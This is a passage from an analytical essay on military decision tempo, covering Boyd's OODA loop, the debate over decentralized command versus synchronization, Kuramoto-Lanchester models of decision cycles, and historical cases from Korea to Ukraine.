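In the Marines' story, a helicopter pilot, Captain Knutsen, discovers an enemy armored column in an area that planners had marked as impassable. Bad weather blocks his radio, and he is nearly half an hour from his airfield, so he lands beside an infantry captain, Takashima, who was his classmate at a Marine school. When Takashima names a crossroads on the map, Knutsen immediately recalls an exercise from the year before in which they swung a regiment into the side of an opposing force. They agree on a plan within a few sentences. The battalion will have to turn 90 degrees and give up its old objectives, but its aim is still to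 find and destroy the main enemy force. Shared experience shortens their conversation, but even in a story written to promote initiative, Takashima still radios his colonel for approval, because turning a battalion is not a captain's decision.

The more enthusiastic advocates of decentralized control forget that it still requires some explicit messages. *Implicit Communications*, in the Marine Corps Gazette, calls decentralized control based on implicit understanding "infinitely more productive" than centralized control based on explicit messages. Boyd wanted forces to need fewer messages, but he also listed superior mobile communications among the keys to the blitzkrieg, because senior commanders needed radios to move reserves and shift the main effort. He blamed immobile communications for part of the German failure in 1918.

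### Watching without interfering

Commanders who delegate still have to know what is going on, or they will base their own, slower decisions on stale information. Boyd's model for this was the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish in the war of June 1967, whom van Creveld had studied. Gavish spent most of his time at his brigades' command posts or flying between them by helicopter. A signals staff listened to his divisions' radio traffic around the clock, and officers in half-tracks followed two of the divisions and reported directly to him. By listening in on one network, he corrected what he called an "entirely false" impression of the battle at a brigadier's headquarters.

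Under this arrangement, reports reach the general without passing through every level, and the units carry on while he listens, so he learns more without slowing them down. The Marines call such a direct source a "directed telescope". They warn that commanders who use it carelessly damage their subordinates' trust. A platoon leader who expects a general to second-guess each move will soon stop acting without permission.

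Boyd thought this kind of assessment should be invisible, while direction should be clear to everyone. By the end of the briefing, he had decided "command and control" was the wrong name for what he meant and proposed "appreciation and leadership" instead.

He also tried to prove that a force that turns its attention inward must fall apart, citing Darwin, the second law of thermodynamics, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. These references add little. Gödel's theorem, for example, applies to systems of logic that can express arithmetic, not to military organizations. The practical point stands without them, because officers who are busy writing reports for one another have less time to watch the enemy.

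### What Boyd conceded

Boyd did not think speed and freedom were enough. In the same briefing he says that variety and rapidity increase friction for the force that uses them as well as for its enemy, and that without harmony and initiative they lead to confusion, disorder and finally chaos. Six quick and inventive platoons without a common aim will block one another's roads, call for the same artillery and sometimes shoot at each other, and these problems will come sooner if the platoons act faster.

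The opposite failure is harmony and initiative without variety and rapidity, which Boyd expected to make a force rigidly uniform, and so predictable and unable to adapt. Lind warns that an enemy can easily get inside the loop of anyone who follows a pattern, so he refuses to give recipes for maneuver warfare. Balck advised officers never to do the same thing twice, because the enemy will have adapted to anything that worked.

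Officers with a common outlook and similar training can guess what their colleagues will do, but so can an enemy who has learned their habits, as with the Corsair pilots' right turn. Boyd hoped that a wide variety of shared experience would let officers understand each other without becoming predictable to outsiders. He never said how much harmony is enough or how a commander could tell that a force had too much, so his warning is easier to apply after a defeat.

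Boyd also thought that a blitzkrieg's weakness was the difficulty of keeping up a fast tempo and holding together while repeatedly shifting strength from one place to another. His proposed defense exploits this by using small mobile teams to ambush the attacking columns and raid their supplies, which slows them and separates them from one another, while an armored reserve waits to strike them from the side. Delegation, a main effort and a common outlook help a fast force hold together longer, but Boyd did not believe that they remove the risk that it will lose cohesion.

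### The case for central timing

The U.S. Army gave more weight to timing than the Marines did. Its doctrine called for synchronization, which Schmitt's *Out of Sync with Maneuver Warfare* describes as arranging activities in time, space and purpose to produce the greatest combat power at the decisive point. Boyd and many Marines disliked synchronization, but there is a serious argument for it.

Some effects require several actions at once. Suppose a defender's guns need 20 minutes to stop a company. Three companies that attack half an hour apart will fail one after another. If all three arrive within a few minutes of each other, the guns can stop one while the other two reach the position. Even if each company chooses the best moment for its own stretch of ground, the attack will fail unless someone coordinates their timing.

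The same is true of anything scarce. If three battalions ask for the same aircraft, none of their commanders can tell whose need is greatest, so an officer above them has to choose. Modern weapons may be making timing even more important. Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, argues that long-range missiles and constant surveillance now endanger any force that stays gathered for long, so units have to stay scattered, come together as briefly as possible to strike, and scatter again.

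Synchronization takes time because everyone has to wait for the slowest. If each company becomes ready at a random moment within an hour, a company is ready after 30 minutes on average, but the last of three is ready after 45, and the last of ten after about 55. A timetable fixed in advance avoids some of the waiting but cannot adapt. According to Timothy Lupfer, an American officer quoted by Lind, the Germans hoped to defeat Allied attacks in 1917 by holding up the infantry with unexpected fire while the artillery barrage meant to protect them crept forward on a schedule the infantry could not change.

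The dispute became public in 1994, after Major Kenneth McKenzie argued in the Marine Corps Gazette, the Marines' professional journal, that synchronization, as he understood it, supported maneuver warfare. He wanted the headquarters of a Marine task force to be its principal planner and warfighter. Replying to his critics in *They Shoot Synchronizers, Don't They?*, he accepted that people could reasonably disagree about whether this centralized too much. Another Gazette contributor, who had studied Soviet doctrine, saw a startling resemblance to the Soviet practice of combining tanks, infantry and artillery under central control.

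Others objected to synchronization itself. *The Myth of Mission Command*, in the Strategy Bridge, describes it as an attempt to build a single mechanized OODA loop shared by every level of an organization. That would abolish Boyd's nested rhythms, since a platoon sharing one loop with its division can go no faster than the division. *If Not Synchronization, What?*, in the Marine Corps Gazette, proposed asynchronous operations, in which the timing of one unit's actions does not depend on another's, so each unit's tasks can succeed whether or not the others are on time.

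Defenders of the Army's approach thought that these attacks confused synchronization with its misuse. In *Misunderstanding Synchronization*, Lemelin (1994) responded to the charge that synchronization was detailed control in disguise by distinguishing the process the Army intended from the way officers misapplied it. Walters (1995) reported in *Is Mission Control the Weakness of Maneuver Warfare?* that a number of military thinkers had also been attacking the Marines' reliance on subordinates' initiative since the 1991 Gulf War.

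The two sides are easier to reconcile than their language suggests when only a few actions in a plan must happen at the same time. A commander can fix the hour of the attack and leave everything before and after it to the companies, which then wait only for that hour and never need permission to act. Because the hour is agreed in advance, they can coordinate the attack without sending messages during the battle, which is what Boyd wanted from implicit coordination.

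Delegation helps much less when every step depends on the one before. Tanks cannot enter a minefield until engineers have cleared a lane, and the infantry behind them cannot advance until the tanks are through. A common outlook saves the officers the time they would have spent asking one another what to do, but the tanks still have to wait for the engineers.

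## A mathematical model of speed and cohesion together

Boyd thought a force needed both speed and harmony, but he never said how much of one could make up for a lack of the other. *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues, 2023) puts both into one set of equations, along with force size and firepower. It combines two older models. The Kuramoto-Sakaguchi model describes how things that repeat a cycle, such as flashing fireflies, fall into step. Frederick Lanchester's 1916 model describes how two armies wear each other down.

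### Decision cycles as points on a circle

In the model, each decision-maker is a point moving around a circle, and one full turn of 360 degrees is one pass through the OODA loop. A platoon leader with a 10-minute cycle moves at 36 degrees a minute, and one with a 30-minute cycle at 12. Left alone, each would keep to this natural speed, but colleagues and enemies change it. For member i of the Blue side, the equation of motion is

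dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ − σ Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) − ζ Σₖ Aᵢₖ sin(θᵢ − θₖ − φ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θᵢ | Member i's position on the circle |
| dθᵢ/dt | Member i's speed at this moment |
| ωᵢ | Member i's natural speed |
| σ | How strongly colleagues pull each other into step |
| Bᵢⱼ | 1 if i and colleague j deal with each other, 0 if not |
| ζ | How strongly a member responds to an enemy |
| Aᵢₖ | 1 if i faces enemy k, 0 if not |
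| φ | The lead that Blue seeks over the enemy |
| Σⱼ, Σₖ | Add up over all colleagues j, or all enemies k |

The term with σ makes members adjust to their colleagues. If i is 30 degrees ahead of a colleague, the sine is 0.5, so i slows down by half of σ and the colleague speeds up by the same amount. The pull is strongest at a gap of 90 degrees and falls to zero at 180. The term with ζ works the same way, but draws i towards a point φ degrees ahead of the enemy. Red's members follow the same equation with their own values.

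Each member's point can be represented by an arrow of length 1 from the center of the circle. A side's cohesion, O, is the length of the average of its members' arrows. It is 1 if all the members are at the same point and 0 if they are spread evenly around the circle.

### Two units with different speeds

Suppose that two Blue units have cycles of 10 and 30 minutes and no enemy to watch. Let w be the difference between their natural speeds, s the strength of their pull on each other, and δ the gap between them. The pull slows the faster unit by s · sin δ and speeds up the slower one by as much, so

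dδ/dt = w − 2s · sin δ

The gap δ between the two units stops changing when sin δ = w/(2s), where w is 24 degrees a minute. Since a sine cannot exceed 1, the units can stay in step only if w is at most 2s. The pair's cohesion is cos(δ/2), the length of the average of two arrows of length 1 that are δ apart.

| Pull s, in degrees a minute | Gap δ | Cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 14° | 0.99 |
| 24 | 30° | 0.97 |
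| 15 | 53° | 0.89 |
| 12 | 90° | 0.71 |
| Below 12 | Never settles | Swings between 0 and 1 |

Cohesion stays high until the pull is almost too weak to keep the two units in step, and then they suddenly fall out of step. While they are in step, both units move at their average speed of 24 degrees a minute and complete a loop every 15 minutes. Larger groups also settle at the average of their natural speeds if the pull is strong enough. In the pair, the fast unit gives up a third of its speed and the slow one doubles its own. A real staff that needs 30 minutes to read its reports is unlikely to double its speed. When tanks have to wait for engineers to clear a minefield, the pair moves at the engineers' pace rather than at the average.

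### What a lead is worth

Lanchester assumed that every soldier can aim at any enemy soldier, so a side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting and how well they shoot:

dB/dt = −r · R

dR/dt = −b · B

B and R are the numbers of Blue and Red soldiers still fighting. Red's effectiveness, r, is the number of Blue soldiers that one Red soldier puts out of action per unit of time, and b is Blue's effectiveness, defined the same way. During the battle, bB² and rR² both fall at the rate 2brBR, so the difference between them stays constant. The side that starts with the larger value therefore wins a fight to the finish. This is Lanchester's square law, in which a side's strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers.

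*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) describes a force that is three times as effective as its enemy but half as large. It loses, because 3 × 1² is less than 1 × 2². But if it can split the enemy into two equal halves and fight them one after the other, it wins with nearly 60% of its soldiers left.

Ahern and colleagues treat each side's effectiveness as its firepower multiplied by a factor for how well it makes decisions:

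Effectiveness = cohesion × (1 + sin(lead))/2

The lead is the side's average position on the circle minus the enemy's. With no lead, both sides have a factor of 0.5 at full cohesion. If Blue leads by 30 degrees, the sine is 0.5, so Blue's factor rises to 0.75 and Red's falls to 0.25. With equal weapons, Blue is then three times as effective as Red, like the smaller force in MacKay's example. The two sides are evenly matched when 0.75B² = 0.25R², so Blue needs only about 58% of Red's numbers. At equal numbers, Blue would match Red with a third of Red's cohesion, because 0.75 × 1/3 is 0.25. But members scattered that widely around the circle have hardly any common position from which to lead.

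The researchers chose the formula behind these figures and did not fit the value of a lead to battle data. They used a sine because it varies smoothly around a circle. At a lead of 90 degrees, Red's effectiveness is zero, so its soldiers cannot hurt anyone, however good their weapons are. McLennan-Smith, Kalloniatis and colleagues (2022), in *Mathematical Modelling of Decision Cycles in a Competitive Environment with Neutral Parties*, used (2 + sin(lead))/2 instead, which never falls below 0.5. With that factor in Lanchester's equations, a 30-degree lead would let Blue break even with 77% of Red's numbers rather than 58%. McLennan-Smith and colleagues acknowledge that such models are hard to validate.

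*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier tests in which the square law matched the daily strength of American forces on Iwo Jima almost perfectly but failed for the tank battle at Kursk. When soldiers fire into an area without aiming at anyone, fighting strength is proportional to numbers instead of their square. Under that rule, a 30-degree lead would let Blue break even with a third of Red's numbers.

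### Seeking too large a lead

A side rarely gets the full lead it seeks, because its enemy is also adjusting. Kalloniatis and Zuparic (2015), in *Fixed points and stability in the two-network frustrated Kuramoto model*, worked out where the lead settles when each side is nearly in step internally. If Red only tries to stay level and both sides respond to each other equally strongly, their result reduces to

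sin(lead − φ/2) = m / (2c · cos(φ/2))

Here m is Blue's average natural speed minus Red's, and c is how strongly members respond to the enemy on average. If the average natural speeds are equal, m is zero and Blue gets half the lead it seeks. In the test case, Red was naturally about 10% faster, with m = −0.048 and 2c = 0.61. These values give the following results.

| Lead Blue seeks | Lead Blue gets | Blue's effectiveness at full cohesion |
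|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5° behind | 0.46 |
| 60° | 25° | 0.71 |
| 120° | 51° | 0.89 |
| 150° | 57° | 0.92 |
| 169° | 29° | 0.74 |
| 171° | Never settles | Varies |

When Blue aims for a point almost half a turn ahead of Red, its own pull and Red's nearly cancel out, and Red's small advantage in natural speed begins to matter. In the simulation, Blue's lead broke down at a target angle between 169 and 171 degrees. Blue then fell behind Red, slid all the way around the circle and briefly settled again, then repeated the process.

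The circle also means that speed alone gives no advantage in the model. Suppose Blue has a 10-minute cycle, Red has a 30-minute cycle, and neither responds to the other. Blue laps Red every 15 minutes, and under the formula it is ahead for half of that time and behind for the other half. Both sides therefore average 0.5, even though Blue completes three loops for each of Red's. In the earlier example, where the situation changed every half hour, the same difference in speed let Blue do the right thing half the time and Red never. Kalloniatis and Zuparic treat lapping as no advantage because the two sides' cycles would become increasingly disconnected. The model therefore suits opponents of similar speed and is of little use for comparing AI agents that complete hundreds of cycles with a ministry that completes one.

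### A hierarchy against a random network

Ahern and colleagues simulated a battle between two sides with equal weapons, each with 21 decision-makers and 2,100 units of strength. Blue was a hierarchy, with one commander, four deputies and four subordinates under each deputy. In Red, any two members had a 40% chance of being linked, giving it about four times as many links as Blue. Each of Blue's 16 lowest-ranking members faced one member of Red. To represent military discipline, the researchers set the pull between members at 8 for Blue and 0.5 for Red.

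They ran the battle for every combination of leads the two sides might seek, from 0 to 180 degrees, and Red won more of them. They attribute this to Red's denser network, but Red's slightly higher natural speed probably explains most of its advantage. They also solved a version that assumes full cohesion on both sides, which reduces the 44 equations to two. This version leaves out who is linked to whom within a side, so the two sides differ only in natural speed, yet it produced a similar pattern of wins and losses.

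When Blue sought a lead of 45 degrees and Red sought 30, Blue won. By the approximate formula, its lead settled at about 2 degrees, but under the square law that was enough for Blue to finish with a quarter of its force when Red had none left. Real armies usually retreat or surrender long before that, so the model exaggerates the effect of small leads. When both sides sought 90 degrees, their pulls canceled out and they took turns being ahead. Red won because its higher natural speed put it ahead first, and Blue never made up for its early losses.

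The results also depend on how losses affect decisions. In one version, a side that lost soldiers became less able to follow the enemy's cycle. Blue, again seeking 45 degrees against Red's 30, stayed barely ahead for most of the battle, but Red then overtook and destroyed it. In another version, losses made a side follow the enemy more closely. This almost erased the differences between hierarchy and network, and many battles ended in stalemate. In one run, Red concentrated so hard on Blue that its own cohesion collapsed. The researchers had no battle data to show which version is more realistic.

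### When a force pulls together too hard

In a second set of simulations, strength could move between members of the same side, and it moved faster when their cycles were in step. Each side had 12 members, of whom only three were in contact with the enemy, and most of its strength lay with two members at the rear. The sides had equal weapons and natural speeds. When Red had no internal pull, Blue did best with a pull of about 0.6 and began to lose when its pull exceeded 1. A moderate pull brought Blue's reserves forward, but a stronger one tied the cycles of its three fighting members too closely to those of the other nine, who had no enemy to stay ahead of, so Red gained the lead.

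A third scenario set a connected Blue force of 50 members against five isolated Red groups. Both sides had a total strength of 13,750, but each Red group had 2,750 against the 500 of the Blue member facing it. With a moderate internal pull, Blue could bring up reserves in time to win even with slightly weaker weapons. A stronger pull brought diminishing returns. The scenario was easy for Blue because Red, by assumption, did not seek a lead. Blue could always win with good enough weapons, however poorly it coordinated.

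McLennan-Smith and colleagues also found that decision-making mattered less than raw strength. In their model of a contest with a neutral party, they varied many settings at once and ranked the settings by their effect on Blue's success. Blue's capacity to reduce Red and Red's rate of recruitment ranked highest, decision speed ranked in the middle, and internal pull ranked lower. Internal pull moved up the ranking when effectiveness depended on the square of cohesion.

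### A neutral third party

Zuparic, Angelova and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators*, added a neutral population, Green, to the contest of decision cycles but left out the fighting. Their example is Afghanistan after 2001, with NATO as Blue, the Taliban as Red and Afghan society as Green. Green responds to both sides but does not try to get ahead of either. Blue deals with Green through its five leaders, and Red through its 16 lower-ranking members.

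With a fairly weak response between the populations, all three settled into a steady arrangement as long as Blue sought a lead over Red of less than about 107 degrees. Between 107 and 156 degrees they did not settle. Above 156 degrees they settled again, but with Green ahead of Blue. Blue's largest lead over Red also came in this range, so Blue had let the bystanders get ahead by concentrating on its enemy. The researchers suggest that Blue might accept this to win Green's trust. Only a narrow range of settings put Blue ahead of both while keeping Green ahead of Red. The reversal may partly be a product of the geometry, since a point 200 degrees ahead on a circle is also 160 degrees behind.

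### Coordination without cost

In all these versions, members learn their colleagues' positions instantly and can respond to any number of them at full strength. Kuramoto's model behaves very differently when messages take time. Yeung and Strogatz (1999), in *Time Delay in the Kuramoto Model of Coupled Oscillators*, found that stable synchrony is impossible for some delays.

Kalloniatis and McLennan-Smith (2023), in *Calibrating Coupling for Collaboration with Kuramoto*, kept messages instant but limited people's attention. They divided the pull σ between two colleagues by the product of their numbers of links. So in a team of N people who all deal with one another, the pull between any two is σ/(N − 1)², which shrinks quickly as the team grows. The largest team that can stay in step has roughly σ/ω_max members, where ω_max is the largest difference between anyone's natural speed and the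 average.

They set this ratio using studies that put the limit for a working team at five to eight people. Taking a limit of eight, they predicted that a leader and separate subordinates could stay in step in a group of 9 to 14. Twentieth-century studies found that managers had a median of ten subordinates and a maximum of 14, although early management theorists recommended no more than five or six. The comparison gives the pull some basis in data, but the data come from offices and not from combat.

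By the same formula, a team can be larger if its members respond to one another more strongly or have more similar natural speeds. Identical copies of an AI model running on the same hardware would have nearly the same natural speed, so differences in speed would do little to limit team size.

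## What wars and command experiments show about tempo

Whether a faster decision cycle really wins is a question for military history and for experiments with human groups.

### Sabres and MiGs over Korea

Boyd's admirers have cited the air war over Korea more than any other case. On paper, the Soviet-built MiG-15 was at least the equal of the American F-86 Sabre. It flew higher, climbed and accelerated better, and often turned more tightly. Yet the U.S. Air Force reported shooting down about ten MiGs for every Sabre it lost, and Boyd put the ratio at 11 to 1 in a 1977 interview. He didn't think better training could explain such a gap. He credited the view from the Sabre's bubble canopy and its hydraulic controls, which he compared to power steering. He thought the controls let American pilots switch maneuvers quickly and so complete their loops sooner.

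Later historians have lowered their estimates of the kill ratio that this theory was meant to explain. Robinson collects these estimates in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* and admits that he had accepted the 10:1 figure in his own book on Boyd. The historian Kenneth Werrell arrived at 8.2. Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson gave more weight to logistics records, since air forces have to account for lost equipment but tend to consider publicity when awarding victories. Thomas Cleaver concluded that the Air Force had inflated its wartime figure by lowering its standards. It did not count a Sabre as a combat loss if the aircraft got home, even if it never flew again, and by 1952 it accepted film of a damaged MiG as proof of a victory.

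| Estimate | MiG-15s destroyed for each Sabre lost |
|---|---|
| U.S. Air Force, wartime | About 10 |
| Werrell | 8.2 |
| Dildy and Thompson, all opponents | 5.8 |
| Dildy and Thompson, two elite Soviet divisions | 1.4 |
| Dildy and Thompson, all other opponents | 9.1 |
| Cleaver | 1.1 to 1.5 |

Dildy and Thompson's three figures imply that the two elite divisions inflicted about 42% of the Sabres' losses while suffering only about 10% of the MiGs'. Every Sabre had a bubble canopy, so the canopy cannot explain why the Americans did six times better against the other MiGs than against the elite divisions, but the opposing pilots' experience can. However, the elite divisions went home in early 1952, and the early Sabres they had faced lacked the fully hydraulic controls of later models, so some of the later improvement may have come from the controls Boyd singled out.

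Robinson lists other causes that have nothing to do with decision cycles. At very high speeds, the MiG could flip over and spin out of control, so some American pilots received credit for MiGs they had never fired at. Sabres also waited above airfields in China to catch MiGs taking off and landing, and these attacks caused almost half the losses of two Soviet divisions between January and August 1952. The Soviet Union replaced whole units at once, so new pilots had no veterans to learn from. To hide its pilots' part in the war, it also barred them from crossing the coast, so damaged American aircraft escaped out to sea. The MiGs' main job was to stop bombers, and on most days they avoided the Sabres.

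The spins may fit Boyd's theory a little better than Robinson allows, because a pilot with a Sabre behind him is more likely to push his aircraft past its limits. We can't tell from a count of crashes how much was due to the pilots' fear and how much to the design flaw.

In the early 1980s, Roger Spiller, who taught at the Army's staff college, wrote in an unpublished critique that Boyd's loop rested on Korean air combat and that classified information might undermine it. Boyd wrote in the margin that the idea had come instead from "anomalies associated with evolution and flight tests of YF-16/17", two prototype fighters of the 1970s. Brown (2021) reproduces the note in *Opportunity Lost* and treats it as conclusive evidence against the Korean origin story, which Polk and many others have repeated. Robinson replies that Korea was still the most prominent example in Boyd's 1978 briefing.

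Both may be right, since Boyd could have got the idea from one source and promoted it with another. The flight tests are much weaker evidence about war, though, because they could show that a fighter gains by changing maneuvers quickly, but not that a slower enemy becomes confused and collapses.

The German pilot Erich Hartmann, whom Robinson also discusses, relied on surprise and on choosing his moment rather than on out-maneuvering his opponents. He claimed 352 victories in 825 engagements during the Second World War, mostly against Soviet aircraft. His routine was to see, decide, attack and break away. If an enemy noticed him before he struck, he left and took what he called a "coffee break". He regarded dogfights as a waste of time.

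The fighters Boyd helped shape have a far better record than the Sabre. Robinson cites 104 victories for the F-15 and 72 for the F-16, with no losses in air combat. But both entered service while the Air Force was rebuilding its pilot training after poor results over Vietnam, so the record reflects training as well as agility.

### The German offensives of 1918 and 1940

In land warfare, both sides of the argument start with the German army. On 21 March 1918 it launched Operation Michael against the British in northern France. Junior officers picked the route, and assault troops went around strongpoints, leaving them for the units behind. The Germans advanced up to 40 miles in two weeks, on a front where earlier attacks had taken months to gain a few miles. But they lost about 240,000 men and stopped short of the rail junction at Amiens, and four more offensives by July brought them no nearer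 to victory.

Small units had acted faster than their opponents, but the army as a whole had not, and the small units' initiative could not make up for its slow supply and divided effort. The infantry soon outran its guns, shells and food, which horses had to drag over old battlefields, while Allied reserves arrived by train and truck. Two days into the attack, General Erich Ludendorff, who was directing it, sent his three armies in diverging directions, so the force no longer had a single main effort.

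In *Military Power* (2004), the American defense analyst Stephen Biddle attributes the Germans' early success to how the two armies used their troops, not to tempo. He argues that results depend mainly on this "force employment". Attackers need cover, dispersion, suppressing fire and small units that move on their own, and defenders need depth and reserves. By his account, the Germans had learned these methods, while the British had packed too many men into shallow forward positions. Boyd and Biddle both think small units need freedom to act, Boyd mostly because it makes the force faster and Biddle mostly because it keeps soldiers alive under fire.

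France in 1940 is a better case for tempo. German tanks came through the Ardennes forest, crossed the river Meuse at Sedan and reached the English Channel a week later, although the Allies had more tanks. Karl-Heinz Frieser's history *The Blitzkrieg Legend* describes the French response at Sedan. On the evening of 13 May, French soldiers near the village of Bulson fled from a rumor of German tanks before any had crossed the river. The local French commander prepared a counterattack that night, waited for orders and for his units to assemble, and attacked the next morning. By then German tanks were across, and they drove his force back. As Boyd's theory predicts, some French troops panicked, and the counterattack came too late for the situation it was meant for.

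However, surprise and poor French planning also explain much of the result. The French high command expected the main attack in Belgium and sent its best mobile troops there. It left Sedan to reserve divisions, which German aircraft bombed for hours before the crossing. Even if the French staff had worked twice as fast, it would still have had to stop three armored divisions with second-rate troops. The delays at Sedan are good evidence that tempo mattered in that battle, but they can't show how much it contributed to the fall of France.

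German tempo was also partly due to disobedience. The high command ordered its tanks to halt on 17 May and again on 24 May. General Heinz Guderian, who led the crossing, got around the first order by calling his continued advance a "reconnaissance".

### The dispute over Boyd's German sources

Boyd drew heavily on German successes like these, but Robinson argues in *The Blind Strategist* (2021) that German generals misled him and that the German army aimed to surround and destroy its enemies, not to paralyze them. Robinson adds that two of Boyd's favorite generals, Hermann Balck and Friedrich von Mellenthin, contradicted many of Boyd's assumptions at US conferences in 1979 and 1980, and that Boyd failed to revise his theory.

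Brown finds the historical chapters strong but rejects the charge that Boyd knowingly deceived his audiences. Robinson relied on a version of *Patterns of Conflict* from 1978, before the conferences took place. The Marine Corps archive holds 33 versions of the slides, several of them later, and Robinson did not examine those. Brown also cites recordings to dispute the claim that Boyd uncritically accepted the British theorist Basil Liddell Hart, whose main book Boyd called "a lot of garbage". This is a good defense of Boyd's honesty, but Brown's review does not compare the early and late slides, which would be needed to show that Boyd learned from the German generals' objections.

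Part of the dispute is over what counts as attrition. According to Peters's review of *The Blind Strategist*, Robinson applies the term to any operation meant to destroy enemy forces, so he treats every German encirclement as evidence against maneuver warfare. Peters replies that maneuver can be a way to destroy an army without heavy losses. Rob Ehlers, in his review for The Strategy Bridge, accepts that the Germans sought great battles and that the disruption of enemy headquarters and supplies was mostly a welcome by-product of moving fast. But nearly all of Boyd's own examples also end in major battles. On this reading, Boyd was wrong about what the Germans intended, but speed may still have helped them win.

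To counter Robinson's claim that Germany performed poorly above the level of single battles, Ehlers also points to its run of successful campaigns from Poland in 1939 to Greece in 1941. The run ended in Russia, where the German army could no longer get by with bad planning, intelligence and supply. Russia was also much larger than any country Germany had beaten, so Germany had to keep an early lead in tempo for months rather than weeks.

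Other defenders keep Boyd's theory without defending his history. Greenwood and Hoffman, in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, concede that his choice of cases was biased but call Robinson's argument against him "both facile and hyperbolic". For strategy they propose a slower cycle, in which identifying the right problem matters more than deciding quickly. Dave Lyle, an Air Force officer, likewise warns in *Looped back in* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that a force obsessed with paralyzing its enemy can speed "headlong toward strategic irrelevance".

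### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

The American-led coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks and then won the ground war in 100 hours. Robinson does not count the campaign as maneuver warfare because the coalition's commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, kept tight control and aimed to destroy the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. Ehlers objects that Robinson leaves out the air campaign, in which pilots had wide latitude to strike supplies and headquarters. But Ehlers also says that synchronization governed the ground offensive, which makes it an awkward example of decentralized speed.

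Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) used computer simulations of 73 Easting, a Gulf War tank battle in which a small American force destroyed a much larger Iraqi one with hardly any losses. When the simulated Iraqis dug their tanks in properly and posted lookouts, or the simulated Americans lost advantages such as their thermal sights, American losses rose sharply. Biddle concluded that so one-sided a result required both advanced technology and a large gap in skill. The skill gap included a gap in cycle time, because Iraqi crews without lookouts were slow to react, though the Iraqis had created much of that gap themselves.

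In 2003 American and British forces overthrew Saddam Hussein in 21 days, with fewer than one in 2,300 of their soldiers killed in action. Participants gave tempo much of the credit. One American commander writes in RealClearHistory's *How We Took Saddam and His Airport by Surprise* (2025) that his troops crossed the Euphrates at a bridge code-named Objective Peach and beat off a night counterattack by several Iraqi brigades. After 50 hours of fighting, he says, they pushed on to Baghdad's airport before the defenders could organize. He concludes that "speed kills". The verdict is similar in an article in the Marine Corps Association's *Implications from Operation Iraqi Freedom for the Marine Corps*: "maneuver warfare worked".

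Biddle challenged this view before Congress that October, in testimony printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). He disputed the common belief that the rapid advance had saved Iraq's oil wells from demolition. Of the 250 wells in the key parts of the southern Rumaila field, the Iraqis had prepared only 22 for demolition, and they set off charges at nine. They had more than 48 hours after the war began to prepare others but did not. The northern Kirkuk field is almost a control group, because the Americans arrived there late. It stayed in Iraqi hands for over three weeks, and nobody blew up a single well. Someone had even piled earth around several of them for protection.

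Biddle attributed the low casualties to the same combination as in 1991. Iraqi troops shot badly and chose poor positions, and American weapons made those mistakes deadly. He warned Congress not to give up troop numbers for speed, since a skilled enemy could hide from long-range weapons and force close combat with higher casualties, as al-Qaeda had done in Afghanistan. Andrew Krepinevich, another witness, thought the German army of 1940 would have easily beaten the Iraqis of 2003.

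Surprise and bad decisions in Baghdad also helped the invaders. Senior Iraqi officers who expected a ground attack thought a long bombing campaign would come first, as in 1991, but the ground and air attacks began together. DefenceTalk's summary of *Why the Iraqi Resistance to the Coalition Invasion Was So Weak* (Hosmer 2007), a RAND study, lists Saddam's belief that he could avoid war with the United States among several causes of the collapse. A faster Iraqi staff would not have corrected this mistake, because the error was in Saddam's orientation.

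The campaign is stronger evidence for delegation and common training than for rapid information. Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone, whose battalion took the bridge at Peach, told MIT Technology Review that he had received "zero information" about the defenders, and Iraqi troops ambushed his men repeatedly on the way. He had to act on what his own soldiers could see. Robert Scales, a retired general who testified with Biddle, thought that units assembled at the last moment, such as the Marines' Task Force Tarawa, fought well because similar training had given them a common outlook. Scales also quoted an officer who knew the position of almost every tank in one Iraqi division but then met fighters in pickup trucks with rocket launchers.

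Ehlers credits Boyd's ideas with the three-week victory and blames policymakers for not expecting an insurgency. Robinson puts more emphasis on the attackers' failure to secure the cities. Either way, the invaders' tempo helped them against an army but did little for them in the years of occupation that followed.

### Ukraine since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began as a war of movement, and that autumn Ukraine retook large areas around Kharkiv and Kherson in fast counteroffensives. Since late 2023 neither side has been able to make a deep advance, although both now have short decision cycles at the front, where a drone operator can spot and destroy a vehicle within minutes.

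According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026), drones threaten everything within 15 to 25 kilometers of the front. Neither army can gather troops or heavy equipment within 30 kilometers of it for a breakthrough. The Russians have resorted to sending one to three infantrymen at a time to slip between Ukrainian positions. They took 22 months to capture the town of Pokrovsk, and in 2025 they gained 13.2 square kilometers a day. On a front of about 1,200 kilometers, that is an average advance of 11 meters a day.

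This is consistent with a theory about relative tempo, because both sides have the same fast weapons, but it is a problem for the simpler advice to shorten the loop. When both sides can find and hit targets quickly, it takes longer to move an army, because anything that gathers or drives in the open is soon attacked. Kasapoglu argues in *Ukraine's Drone War* that maneuver has always relied on concentrating forces at a decisive place to surprise an enemy and break its cohesion, and that the war has shown how badly this suits modern combat. The lessons for the U.S. Army in *Innovation and Adaptation Lessons from the Russia-Ukraine War* still include the value of decentralized mission command, as well as the friction that constant surveillance causes.

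The two armies have also been competing to adapt, though more slowly. In early 2025 a Russian drone unit called Rubikon found effective ways to strike Ukrainian supply routes far behind the front. Ukraine began hunting its operators by August and had badly weakened it by early 2026. Rubikon's rapid expansion probably also lowered its quality, as new recruits could not match its founding specialists. Meanwhile, Ukraine required all its units to use Delta, a program that combines drone video and other reports into one shared picture, and spent months striking Russian air defenses and supply lines before it attacked. In March 2026 its armored vehicles got 19 kilometers behind previously observed Russian positions.

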